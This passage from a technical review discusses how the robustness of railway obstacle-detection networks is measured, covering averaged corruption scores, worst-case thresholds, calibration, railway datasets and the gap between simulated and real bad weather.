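The choice of severities limits what these averages can show. Xie and colleagues avoided levels that destroy performance entirely, and *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol for the same reason. This makes sense for comparing networks, because a test on which they all score zero cannot separate them. But a safety case must identify the point at which a network stops working, and these benchmarks leave out some of the conditions where that would happen.

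### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Detector A has a clean AP of 40 and detector B has 34. Developers test both at five severities each of fog and low light.

| Detector and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in fog | 36 | 32 | 26 | 20 | 12 | 25.2 |
| A in low light | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 34.0 |
| B in fog | 31 | 29 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 27.0 |
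| B in low light | 32 | 31 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 30.0 |

For A, mPC is (25.2 + 34.0) / 2 = 29.6, and rPC is 29.6 / 40 = 74%. For B, mPC is 28.5, and rPC is 28.5 / 34, or about 84%. A has the higher mPC and B has the higher rPC, because B loses a smaller share of its performance but starts from a lower score.

Of the two metrics, mPC is more relevant to a train, for the same reason that a fixed minimum score is a better rule than a limit on the drop. But A has the higher mPC, even though its AP in the densest fog is 12, about half of B's 23. Neither average shows this weakness, because A's good results in low light and thin fog offset it.

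The ranking by mPC also depends on treating fog and low light as equally common. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected performance when each corruption occurs as often as it does in the real world, but their benchmark, like the later ones, gives every corruption the same weight. If fog accounts for 80% of the bad conditions on a line, A's weighted average is 0.8 × 25.2 + 0.2 × 34 = 27.0, and B's is 27.6. B scores higher whenever fog's share exceeds about 69%. The average also gives the five severities equal weight, so the densest fog counts as much as the thinnest, however often each occurs.

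Another way to combine conditions is to put all the corrupted images into one test set and calculate AP once, as *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does for lidar. The result is not interchangeable with mPC, because a single AP calculation ranks the detections from all conditions together by confidence. False detections in one condition can therefore rank above correct ones in another and lower the score. The score still doesn't show which condition caused a poor result.

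An average over conditions can hide large differences between them. Xie and colleagues report that one version of the detector BEVerse kept 48.6% of its performance on average over eight corruptions, but 68.2% when cameras failed and 12.7% in the dark. The ranking of networks can also change with the condition. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, snow reversed the order of 17 of 55 pairs of models.

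### Worst conditions and separate thresholds

The simplest remedy is to report the lowest score in the table, which is 12 for A and 23 for B. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) use a more informative version for models that estimate one quantity, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors' readings. They simulate ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and a reading that sticks at one value, and apply each to one sensor at a time, raising the severity in 20 steps.

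Besides mPC and rPC, they report the lowest severity at which any fault in any sensor makes the model no better than a predictor that always outputs the average of the training data. All six types of model they tested reached that point under at least one fault. A low figure can show that a model fails early under one fault even though its average performance declines gradually.

Detectors have no equally natural trivial predictor, but engineers can use a minimum AP instead. With a minimum of 22, detector A first fails at fog severity 4, and B does not fail within the range tested. If the severities have physical units, this result can help set the limits of the ODD.

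A worst score depends on the most extreme test that someone chose to include, so adding a sixth level of fog could lower it without any change in the detector. It also doesn't reflect how often the worst condition occurs. And the lowest of 75 scores is probably low partly by chance, especially if the test set is small. Vinaykumar and Kamasani estimate the uncertainty in their scores by drawing 1,000 random samples from their test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores for each sample.

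Setting a separate threshold for each condition, as Schnitzer and colleagues do in their requirements for the track detector, retains more information. Suppose the railway requires an AP of at least 20 at every severity of fog and at least 29 at every severity of low light. A fails in the densest fog, where its AP is 12, and B fails in the lowest light, where its AP is 28. Neither is acceptable, although one has the better mPC and the other the better rPC. The developers also know which condition to work on for A and for B.

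*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human eyesight to decide how severe the tests should be. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in pictures altered by frost, blur, noise and other transformations. The researchers measured how much each alteration degraded the picture, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1, and estimated the level at which people's performance began to suffer. The limit for frost was 0.84. The network's accuracy on frosted images within that limit must then be at least as high as on the originals.

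This gives the tests a range that does not depend on how well current networks perform, and it is a natural starting point for a system that replaces a driver. The limits would not transfer to trains, though, because the participants were recognising cars in ordinary photographs. A railway would have to repeat the experiment with images of people and obstacles several hundred metres down a track.

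### Stability of the output

All the scores so far require labelled images. Researchers can also measure, without labels, whether a network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly.

Hendrycks and Dietterich turn each test photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture gradually changes, for example by getting brighter or tilting slightly. The flip probability is the share of transitions between successive frames where the predicted class changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 transitions, so if the class changes 6 times, the flip probability is 0.2. Hu and colleagues have a similar requirement, "prediction-preservation", that a network should give the same answer before and after an alteration that people can tolerate.

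Developers can check whether a detector's output stays the same when a little noise is added to an image, without needing labels. This is useful for railways because trains can record far more video than annotators can label. If a detected person disappears when the noise is added, one of the two outputs must be wrong, and developers can find such cases automatically. However, a stable output isn't necessarily correct, since a detector could miss the same person in every frame.

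Vinaykumar and Kamasani's measure of box stability has a related limitation. It uses labels to establish which people a detector finds in both the clean and the corrupted image, then compares the two predicted boxes for each person by IoU. The boxes mostly stayed on the person. But the comparison excludes anyone the detector loses, so a detector can have steady boxes and very low recall. An operator looking at the output would have no warning either, because the output looks the same whether the detector has missed everyone or nobody is there.

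### Confidence under corruption

A train reacts only to boxes whose confidence is above a threshold, which developers have to set in advance. AP does not measure the effect of this threshold, because it uses the confidences only to rank the boxes. If fog halved all five confidences in the earlier example, their order and the AP would stay the same. But the highest would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, and a train with a threshold of 0.5 would not react to anyone.

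Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore chose each detector's threshold on clean images and kept it fixed during the corrupted tests. They tested three detectors on two sets of aerial photographs containing people. When they simulated a dim dusk exposure, with less than a twentieth of the original light, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both datasets. In rain, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on one of the datasets. The researchers also calculated AP, which does not depend on the threshold. AP also collapsed in low light, so a different threshold would not have prevented the failure.

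Confidence is also useful to the rest of the train's software if it means what it appears to mean. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, about 60% of those with 0.6, and so on. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced a measure of the mismatch called detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). In its basic form, developers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and calculate

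D-ECE = Σ𝑏 (*n𝑏* / *n*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − precision in bin *b*|

where *n𝑏* is the number of boxes in the bin and *n* is the total.

Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes in fog. Fifty have an average confidence of 0.9, and 40 of these are correct, a precision of 0.8. The other fifty have an average confidence of 0.6, and 15 are correct, a precision of 0.3. The D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, so confidence differs from precision by an average of 20 percentage points, and it is too high in both groups. A train that brakes for every box with confidence above 0.5 would make more unnecessary stops than its designers would expect from the confidence scores.

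*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that takes the position of the box into account. A correct detection gets full credit only if its centre is exactly right, and the credit falls to zero at an error of 2 m. A box half a metre off counts as 0.75. An error of half a metre can wrongly place a person inside or outside the space a train needs, so this version suits a railway better, although 2 m would be a generous limit.

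Developers can correct a detector's confidences after training by comparing them with its actual precision on a set of labelled images. Beemelmanns and colleagues explain that this often fails in unfamiliar conditions because the usual methods apply the same correction to every input, which assumes that new data resemble the old. Their method also estimates how closely the network's internal representation of an object resembles those from training, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. It improved calibration in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

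Accuracy and calibration often deteriorate together. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a small network that classifies traffic signs. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell below 70% in the heaviest snow, and its calibration error rose above 30%. Training on realistic artificial snow raised accuracy to about 76% and reduced calibration error to about 20%. Even then, the network's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had classified a sign correctly.

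Methods that improve calibration on clean images may help less on corrupted ones, depending on the detector. *Cal-DETR* (2023) reports a training method that reduced one detector's calibration error by 4.4 percentage points on clean COCO images and by 1.9 points on corrupted copies. For a second detector, the reduction was slightly larger on the corrupted images.

D-ECE covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. If ten people stand on the line in fog and the detector finds one, with a confidence that matches its precision, the nine it misses do not affect the score. A calibration score is therefore useful for a train only alongside recall measured in the same fog, at the threshold the train will use.

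## What have tests on railway data found?

Most corruption benchmarks use street scenes or everyday photographs, so their figures may not apply to railways. Fewer tests use railway images, and most of those vary factors such as location, object size or obstacle type rather than the weather. One 2025 study measures how much rain, fog and darkness worsen detection, but only on an 80 m test site.

### General detectors on railway images

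Bätz and colleagues built RAIL-BENCH so that developers could compare models on the same railway images under the same rules. Its main dataset has 2,500 images, taken from recordings by German rail researchers and from YouTube videos. Successive frames from a train can be almost identical, especially on rural lines with one or two tracks, so the team picked images by hand and took more from complicated places, such as stations, sets of points and level crossings. Because of this selection, the scores don't measure performance on an average kilometre of line.

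The team divided the images into 1,500 for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for the final test. They kept all images of a place in the same set, because a network could otherwise score well by memorizing a station from the training images. The correct answers for the test set are not public, so developers upload their network's output to a server that scores it. This makes it harder to tune a network to the test.

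The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for two detectors. Each was first trained only on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and then retrained on railway images.

| Object | YOLO11L, COCO only | YOLO11L, retrained | DINO-DETR, COCO only | DINO-DETR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45.4 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Train | 35.8 | 43.9 | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 26.9 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
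| Bicycle | 6.9 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Signal | 9.1 | 26.7 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Mast for overhead wires | 0.0 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 51.7 |

The gain for masts was the largest but the least informative about robustness, because COCO has no class for masts or signal poles and a detector trained only on COCO could not report them. COCO does have a class for people, and DINO-DETR gained almost 17 points on it. Bätz and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to the different visual conditions on a railway. However, retraining made YOLO11L slightly worse at finding bicycles.

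The benchmark also has three levels of difficulty. "Easy" covers objects with a box of at least 2,500 pixels that are less than 25% hidden. "Moderate" lowers the minimum to 900 pixels and allows up to 75% to be hidden, and "hard" covers every object. A person whose box is 20 by 50 pixels is large enough for the moderate level, while one whose box is 10 by 25 pixels counts only at the hard level. The scores below are mAP over all classes and IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

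| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11L, COCO only | 20.4 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| YOLO11L, retrained | 35.1 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| DINO-DETR, COCO only | 21.6 | 14.9 | 10.7 |
| DINO-DETR, retrained | 39.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 |

Retraining raised the scores at every level, partly because it added the two classes of pole, but it hardly changed the share of its score that each detector lost on harder objects. All four scored between 48% and 53% as high at the hard level as at the easy level. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern with corruptions, where newer networks scored better overall but their scores did not fall by less. The hard level also includes the easy objects, so the score for small or hidden objects alone is probably lower.

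### Plants between the rails

RAIL-BENCH has a separate set of 740 images for vegetation, 110 of them for the final test. For 65 of the test images, Bätz and colleagues also knew where the rails were, so they could calculate the IoU for the strip between the rails. The large drop in that strip described earlier for DeepLabV3+ also occurred in the other two networks they tested.

| Network | Training data | IoU, whole image | IoU, between the rails |
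|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | RailSem19 | 84.2 | 23.7 |
| Mask2Former | RailSem19 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | RailSem19 | 84.7 | 16.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 | RAIL-BENCH | 86.0 | 41.8 |
| Mask2Former | RAIL-BENCH | 89.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepLabV3+ | RAIL-BENCH | 90.0 | 60.3 |

When trained on RailSem19, an older public dataset, the three networks score within one point of each other over whole images. SegFormer scores lowest over whole images but highest between the rails, so the whole-image score would be a poor way to choose a network for this task. RailSem19's missing labels explain only part of the low scores between the rails, because DeepLabV3+ still scores 30 points lower there than over the whole image when trained on images with the right labels. With only 65 images, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

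These tests all concern new places, small objects and particular parts of the image. The RAIL-BENCH images show various weather conditions, but Bätz and colleagues do not give separate scores for each condition.

### Rain, fog, darkness and distance

In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) measured how much performance detectors lost under different conditions. They trained the detectors on artificial images, which they made by pasting people, animals, vehicles and rocks into 10,000 frames from videos of train journeys in five countries. They cut these objects out of photographs or produced them with an image generator. The test images were real and came from a site in Chengdu, China, with machines to make rain and smog. A camera mounted 4 m high filmed people, rocks, branches, parcels and boards on the track.

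The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Condition | RT-DETR | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.7 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Fog | 46.8 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Dark | 34.1 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 30.7 |

The detectors kept 84–89% of their normal score in rain, 61–73% in fog and 49–54% in the dark. RT-DETR performed best in every condition but still lost almost half its score in the dark.

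Guo and Rambach think the likely cause is a lack of foggy and dark images in the training data, whose backgrounds were sunny, rainy or snowy. If so, retraining on such images might recover part of the loss. The experiment did not include a detector trained on fog or darkness, so it cannot show how large that part is. The tables also give no margins of error.

The fog results would probably be worse at the longer distances that matter on a main line. In the earlier fog example, 47% of the light from an object 75 m away reaches the camera, compared with 2% from an object 400 m away.

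Scores fell with distance even without bad weather. RT-DETR's mAP dropped from 74.2 for obstacles within 15 m to 48.1 for those at 60–75 m, where the other three detectors scored between 41.7 and 43.7. At 70 m, obstacles were less than 20 pixels in size. A longer lens would enlarge them, so size in pixels is a better guide to the limit than distance. Distance still matters for a train with this camera, though, because at the emergency deceleration of 1 m/s² used earlier, a train can stop within 75 m only from about 44 km/h or less.

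Guo and Rambach also scored the detector on whole 15-second videos. They ran it on ten frames a second and took a majority vote, which was right for 93–97% of the videos. Combining frames therefore helps a detector that is unreliable on single images. But a train at 130 km/h travels about 540 m in 15 seconds, so the detector would need to produce a result much sooner.

Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but few railway results have been published. In *Railway LiDAR semantic segmentation based on intelligent semi-automated data annotation*, Wulff, Schäufele and colleagues (2024) trained a network to assign every lidar point to one of nine classes. On 25 test scans, its IoU was 88% for people, 58% for rails and 51% for the track bed. The sensor's protective housing reflected some of the laser light, and only about a third of the recorded points remained after the team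 removed reflections and other noise. All the scans came from a single run on one line in the German Ore Mountains, so the scores don't measure how lidar performance varies with the weather.

### Obstacles missing from the training data

An ordinary detector reports only the classes it learned, and no railway can list everything that might end up on the track. Anomaly detection doesn't need such a list, because the network learns what clear track looks like and the software treats anything else on the track as a possible obstacle.

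Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, tested this idea on a dataset they call FishyRails. They made its 7,142 test images by pasting objects from everyday photographs onto RailSem19 images, adjusting the brightness and blurring the edges. Their network classifies each pixel as railway-like or not, using only a patch 21 pixels wide around it. It was trained on images of clear track and scenes without railways, so it needed no examples of obstacles on rails.

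An area marked by the network counted as correct if its centre lay inside the object's true box. The researchers combined precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Their network scored 0.863, compared with 0.535 for DeepLabV3, a larger segmentation network that takes in much more of the image.

The wider view was a disadvantage here. DeepLabV3's training images showed only track between the rails, so it tended to classify anything there as track and missed small objects and objects similar in colour to the background. Widening the patch in the researchers' own network from 21 to 51 pixels also lowered its F1 score, to 0.832. A network that uses less context is less able to label an area as track just because track usually appears there.

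The small network had the opposite weakness on unfamiliar track. In one image it marked sand between the rails as an obstacle, because the training images contained too little sand. It also cannot distinguish dangerous unknown objects from harmless ones. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) lists cardboard boxes, newspapers and falling snow among the things a level-crossing detector should ignore, but an anomaly detector might stop the train for any of them.

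FishyRails is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because the researchers placed objects in the test images, whereas a train mostly runs on empty track. They also report an AUROC of 0.926, which is the probability that a randomly chosen obstacle pixel gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen track pixel. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, advises against this measure when anomalies are very rare. Suppose 1,000 pixels show an obstacle and a million show clear track. A threshold that marks 90% of the obstacle pixels and 5% of the track pixels would mark 900 pixels correctly and 50,000 wrongly. Fewer than 2% of the marked pixels would belong to an obstacle, even though the AUROC could be above 0.9.

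The test also assumes that the software knows where the track is, from a map and the train's position. On a real train, an error in either would move the search area away from the track.

Guo and Rambach took another approach to unknown obstacles. They filled random polygons with random textures, pasted them onto the track and labelled them "unseen obstacles". RT-DETR then reached an AP between 63 and 69 for steel boards, parcels and cubes that were not in the training data. Detectors sometimes mistook a parcel or cube for a rock, which would make little difference to a train. RT-DETR's AP for branches was only 48.4, which Guo and Rambach attribute to the branches' complicated shape. This is a serious weakness on a railway, where fallen trees are a common hazard.

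Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSDaR-AR* that an object pasted into an image often has the wrong size or appearance, exists only in a single frame and is missing from the lidar data. They instead draw three-dimensional obstacles, such as a boulder or an animal, into real recordings from OSDaR23. Each obstacle appears in both the camera images and the lidar points, and it looks larger as the train approaches. Their public dataset has 18 such sequences with 1,800 frames.

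The method depends on knowing exactly where the camera was. In one sequence, the position data in OSDaR23 placed a reference point an average of 81 pixels from where it should have been. Aligning the positions with the track reduced the error to 31 pixels, but in another sequence it only reduced the error from 78 pixels to 77. If such errors make a virtual boulder drift across the image, a detector that combines several frames might respond to the drift instead of the boulder.

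### Errors that pass from one network to the next

A train's perception system contains several networks, and an error in one can cause an error in another. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) developed a way to trace such errors using metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a program's output may change when its input changes in a known way. For example, adding light fog to a picture should not make the system detect a new speed sign. Like the stability checks described earlier, this method needs no labelled images.

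They applied the method to a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. An object detector looks for signals, signs, masts and crossings. When it finds certain objects, such as a speed sign, it activates one of five classifiers to read the details. They tested the system on images from RailSem19, applying the same 15 corruptions at five severities that Michaelis and colleagues used for detectors.

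The detector passes if its output on the altered image meets all of these conditions:

- It contains no objects that were absent from the output on the original.
- Each remaining box overlaps its original with an IoU above 0.9.
- Each remaining object keeps its class.
- It activates no additional classifiers.

A classifier passes if its answer stays the same.

The IoU condition is strict for small objects. A box 20 pixels wide that moves sideways by two pixels has an IoU of 0.82 with its original and fails. But the conditions don't penalize missed objects, so a detector that finds nothing in fog meets all of them. SETA also records a fault when a classifier that ran on the original image does not run on the altered one. This would reveal a missed speed sign but not a missed mast, because masts have no classifier. The same gap in a test of an obstacle detector would let a missed person go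 unnoticed.

To locate the source of errors, SETA calculates how often each network broke its rules on the altered images where the system failed. It then divides each rate by the sum of the rates. If the detector broke its rules in 80% of the failures and a classifier in 40%, their shares of the blame are 0.67 and 0.33. Chowdhury and D'Souza stress that this is a correlation. The classifier may have failed only because the detector passed it a badly placed box.

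Their results for the three networks that were active in the tests are as follows.

| Corruption | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Glass blur | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Frost | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Contrast | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
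| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Shot noise | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These figures are hard to interpret. Shares of the blame should add up to 1 in each row, but they add up to 1.05 for brightness and 0.10 for impulse noise. Chowdhury and D'Souza write that the detector is particularly vulnerable to fog, which suggests that higher figures mean more harm. Changes in brightness would then be the most harmful corruption and impulse noise the least. But Michaelis and colleagues found that impulse noise does far more damage than fog. The order would make more sense if the figures showed how often the output stayed consistent. Until it is clear what the figures measure, the table cannot support a ranking of weather conditions for railways.

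The underlying method did better on ordinary image classifiers. Chowdhury and D'Souza used it to estimate the accuracy of three networks on small everyday images, and the estimates were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points above the true values. Such estimates can easily be too high because the method counts a network as consistent when it gives the same wrong answer twice. The railway part of the study covers only signs and signals, so it provides no evidence about people or obstacles on the line.

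### What the public datasets cover

Tests can cover only the conditions in the available recordings. The table describes four public datasets that researchers often use or have recently added.

| Dataset | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 camera images from 530 videos in 38 countries | No lidar or radar; few labelled objects apart from rails |
| OSDaR23 | 45 sequences from cameras, infrared cameras, lidar and radar | About 154 seconds in total; no rural lines |
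| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 camera frames with 33,556 boxes around people | One site on one day; no night recordings |
| OSDaR26 | 77 sequences from several types of sensor, including rural lines | About 29 minutes in total |

RailSem19 covers by far the widest range of places, while OSDaR23 has richer sensor data. Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues recorded that data in Hamburg in September 2021 (*OSDaR23*, 2023). But the train covered only about 426 m across all 45 sequences, less than the 652 m it would need to stop from 130 km/h. According to Nesti and colleagues, only three sequences show a moving train for 100 frames, or ten seconds.

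In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) always had the train move away from the people being recorded, because recording people in front of a moving train is dangerous. This makes the video unsuitable for software that tracks objects over time from an approaching train. The amateur actors included children, elderly people and people with a walking disability. Some wore warning jackets, and one lay on the track. The team left the faces unblurred so that a network could not learn to detect people from blurred patches.

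The camera also limits the range at which RailGoerl24 can test detection. It spreads 1,920 pixels over a field of view of 85.7 degrees, so a person 1.7 m tall would be about 18 pixels high at 100 m and 4 pixels high at 400 m. The dataset is useful for testing whether a detector recognises a person in an unusual position, but it cannot show whether the detector would find that person at main-line braking distance.

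A larger collection is available only on request. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes 88 minutes of recordings from Hamburg and Berlin with just over 7 million annotations, almost 1.5 million of them of people. The data are less varied than these totals suggest, because the same object is counted again in every frame and for every sensor. The 225 wheelchair annotations, for instance, may be of only one or two wheelchairs.

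A new benchmark may reuse existing recordings and so add no new conditions. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 21,000 questions, written with the help of an AI model, that test how well other models understand the view from a train's cab. Its images come from RailSem19 and RailGoerl24. All 584 video scenes come from RailGoerl24, so every video question concerns the same test centre on the same day in April.

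### Conditions without a railway measurement

No published railway measurements were found for low sun, glare at a tunnel exit, water, dirt or ice on the lens, or combinations such as rain at night. For snow and frost, the only results found are from SETA's simulated images, and their scores are unclear. For rain, fog and darkness, the only measured losses found are from the 80 m site in Chengdu, and none are from a moving train.

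There are also no figures for how much bad weather degrades a train's lidar or radar. Yan and Bengtsson describe the effects on each type of sensor mostly in words, noting for example that radar passes through fog and rain better than light does but may merge two objects that are close together. They call for datasets recorded in bad weather. Some developers already prepare their networks for such conditions. Valach and Gruber, for example, added simulated rain, fog, snow and sun flare to the training images for their tram system. This may make a network more robust, but it does not measure how the network performs in real weather.

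Existing recordings could fill some of the gaps. The organisers of RAIL-BENCH could label each of their 500 test images by weather and light and publish separate scores. But if only 5% of the images show fog, the fog score would depend on 25 images, probably taken in different places from the clear ones. Bätz and colleagues also list Nordland, a set of videos of the same 728 km journey in Norway, recorded four times in different seasons. Researchers could run a detector on the summer and winter videos of the same stretch and look for fixed objects, such as signals or masts, that it finds in only one of them.

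## Do simulated disturbances predict behaviour in real bad weather?

Tests with artificial fog are useful to a railway only if real fog affects the perception model in much the same way. Researchers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between simulated and real data, together with its effect on a model. The direct comparisons described here concern rain in road driving. Simulated and real rain sometimes produced almost the same average score but different errors.

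### Why testers simulate

A driverless train has to cope with situations that cameras have seldom recorded. Schnitzer and colleagues give railway accidents as an example. Footage of an obstacle on the track in dense fog is rarer still, because a train has to encounter both at once while recording. Staging such scenes with real people would be dangerous. Siemens Mobility adds in its final report on the safe.trAIn project that test runs on a working railway are possible only to a limited extent and take a lot of effort.

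Simulation can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. In an example from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a simulated train approaches a level crossing where a car is parked on the tracks. The software detects several objects, classifies two as in the train's path, and responds with the headlights, the horn and the service brake (the ordinary brake). If the train is too close to stop with the service brake, the software applies the emergency brake.

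Simulation also lets testers choose how hard it rains. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, 2019) point out that no existing dataset combined labelled objects with systematically measured rainfall. Most road recordings indicate, at most, whether it was raining. If a railway's ODD permits rain up to 50 mm an hour, such recordings cannot show how well a detector works at that limit.

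### Three ways to make bad weather

The simplest way to simulate bad weather is to apply a filter to a clear image, as most of the corruption benchmarks described earlier do. Filters are fast and usually leave every object in place, so the original labels still apply. But many ignore the scene's depth. Rain filters often draw similar streaks over the whole picture and leave the ground looking dry.

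Tests with simulated rain are too easy if the ground stays dry. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026), a study funded through Europe's Rail, added rain to street scenes in stages. Two segmentation networks scored much lower with reflections on the wet road than with streaks and fog alone, and slightly lower again with puddles. Wet sleepers and standing water might have a similar effect on a track detector, but the study did not include railway images.

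The second method, physics-based rendering, calculates how rain would change the light that reaches the camera. Halder and colleagues start with the distance to every point in the image. Most raindrops are too far away to see individually and dim the view like fog. The share of light that gets through follows the earlier fog formula, with a density that depends on the rainfall:

*t* = e^(−0.312 *R*^0.67 *d*)

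where *R* is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and *d* is the distance in kilometres. In moderate rain of 10 mm an hour, 93% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, and 56% of the light from an object 400 m away. At 50 mm an hour, the figures are 81% and 18%.

A simulator then calculates the position and movement of each drop larger than 1 mm. The program draws these drops as streaks, adjusts their brightness to the surrounding light, and blurs those that are out of focus.

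This method lets researchers control the rainfall, but the ground still looks dry and the sky may still look sunny. It is also slow. Rendering rain of 100 mm an hour took about two minutes per image on one processor core in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020). If another network estimates the distances from a single image, its errors put too much or too little haze in front of objects.

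Generative models, the third method, learn what rain looks like from photographs. Tremblay and colleagues trained one on clear and rainy street images, which did not have to show the same places. It made roads look convincingly wet, but it also added the reflection of a nonexistent pole in the middle of a street. It blurred entire images, probably because the rainy training photographs were taken through drops on the lens. Testers also could not set the amount of rain.

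General-purpose image generators can make worse mistakes. When Tijink and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana to add rain to street scenes, it sometimes removed moving objects. If a generator removed a person from a railway image, the label would still include that person, and a detector that correctly found nobody would be counted as wrong.

Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate the realism of the rain in images on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs averaged 0.77, images from a generative model 0.68 and physics-based images 0.44. Images that combined the two methods, using the generative model to make the scene look wet and the physics-based method to add a chosen amount of rain, averaged 0.52. The purely generated images scored well despite their impossible reflections, so looking realistic to people is weak evidence that an image will affect a detector as real rain does.

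### Two requirements for the reality gap

Schnitzer and colleagues propose two requirements for simulated data. The first is that a network must perform about equally well on real and simulated images:

|*PI*(*D*real) − *PI*(*D*synth)| ≤ *ε*

Here *PI* is again the mean IoU, *D*real and *D*synth are the two sets of images, and *ε* is the largest difference that the project's experts accept. If *ε* is 0.03, for example, a track detector that scores 0.74 in real fog and 0.76 in simulated fog meets the requirement.

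A detector can score the same on real and simulated fog images by coincidence if the two sets show different track layouts. Suppose that in clear weather it would score 0.90 on the track in the real fog images and 0.80 on the track in the simulated ones. If it scores 0.70 on both foggy sets, real fog lowered its score by 0.20 and simulated fog lowered it by only half as much.

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that a performance comparison depends too heavily on the choice of datasets, so their second requirement concerns the activity inside the network. Each artificial neuron produces a number, its activation, in response to an image. Developers record the activations in one or more chosen layers for the real and the simulated images, then calculate the distance between the two distributions. This distance must again stay below a threshold set in advance.

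An invented example with only two neurons shows how this works. To keep it simple, each neuron counts as either on or off.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Share of real fog images | Share of simulated fog images |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 50% | 20% |
| On | Off | 30% | 30% |
| Off | On | 15% | 15% |
| Off | Off | 5% | 35% |

One simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the last two columns, which is (30 + 0 + 0 + 30) / 2 = 30 percentage points. With a threshold of 10 points, the simulated fog fails, even if the detector's mean IoU is the same on both sets. Both neurons stay off in 35% of the simulated images but only 5% of the real ones, so the network may be using different features to find the track.

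A real layer can have thousands of neurons and far more possible activation patterns than there are test images, so developers have to summarise the activations. The result depends on the summary, layer and distance measure they choose. Some differences in activations are also harmless. For example, a group of neurons might respond to a particular camera's colours without affecting where the network places the rails.

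Both requirements also need real images for comparison, and disturbances are simulated because such images are scarce. Fog on an empty line is easier to record than fog with a person on the track, so a railway could check simulated fog fairly directly for its track detector but would have much less real data for its person detector.

### Simulated and real rain on roads

Tremblay and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv2 on real images from nuScenes, a road dataset, and on clear nuScenes images with simulated rain.

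| Type of rain | mAP in clear weather | mAP in rain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, amount unknown | 32.5 | 16.3 | 50% |
| Physics-based, 200 mm an hour | 34.6 | 20.4 | 59% |
| Generative and physics-based combined, 100 mm an hour | 34.6 | 7.5 | 22% |

Elsewhere in the paper, mAP on the real images falls from 24.7 in clear weather to 11.1 in rain, a slightly larger relative loss.

The physics-based rain did less harm than the real rain, even at 200 mm an hour, an extreme rate that usually lasts only minutes outside the tropics. The combined method did far more harm at 100 mm an hour. An engineer who relied on one of these simulations could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the harm done by real rain.

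The simulated and real images are also difficult for different reasons. The real ones are dark and have drops on the lens but show no falling rain, whereas the physics-based method draws falling rain and leaves the lens clean. Matching scores would therefore not have shown that the simulation reproduced the cause of the errors. The 609 real rainy images came from only 15 scenes, so part of the difference in scores may be due to the locations.

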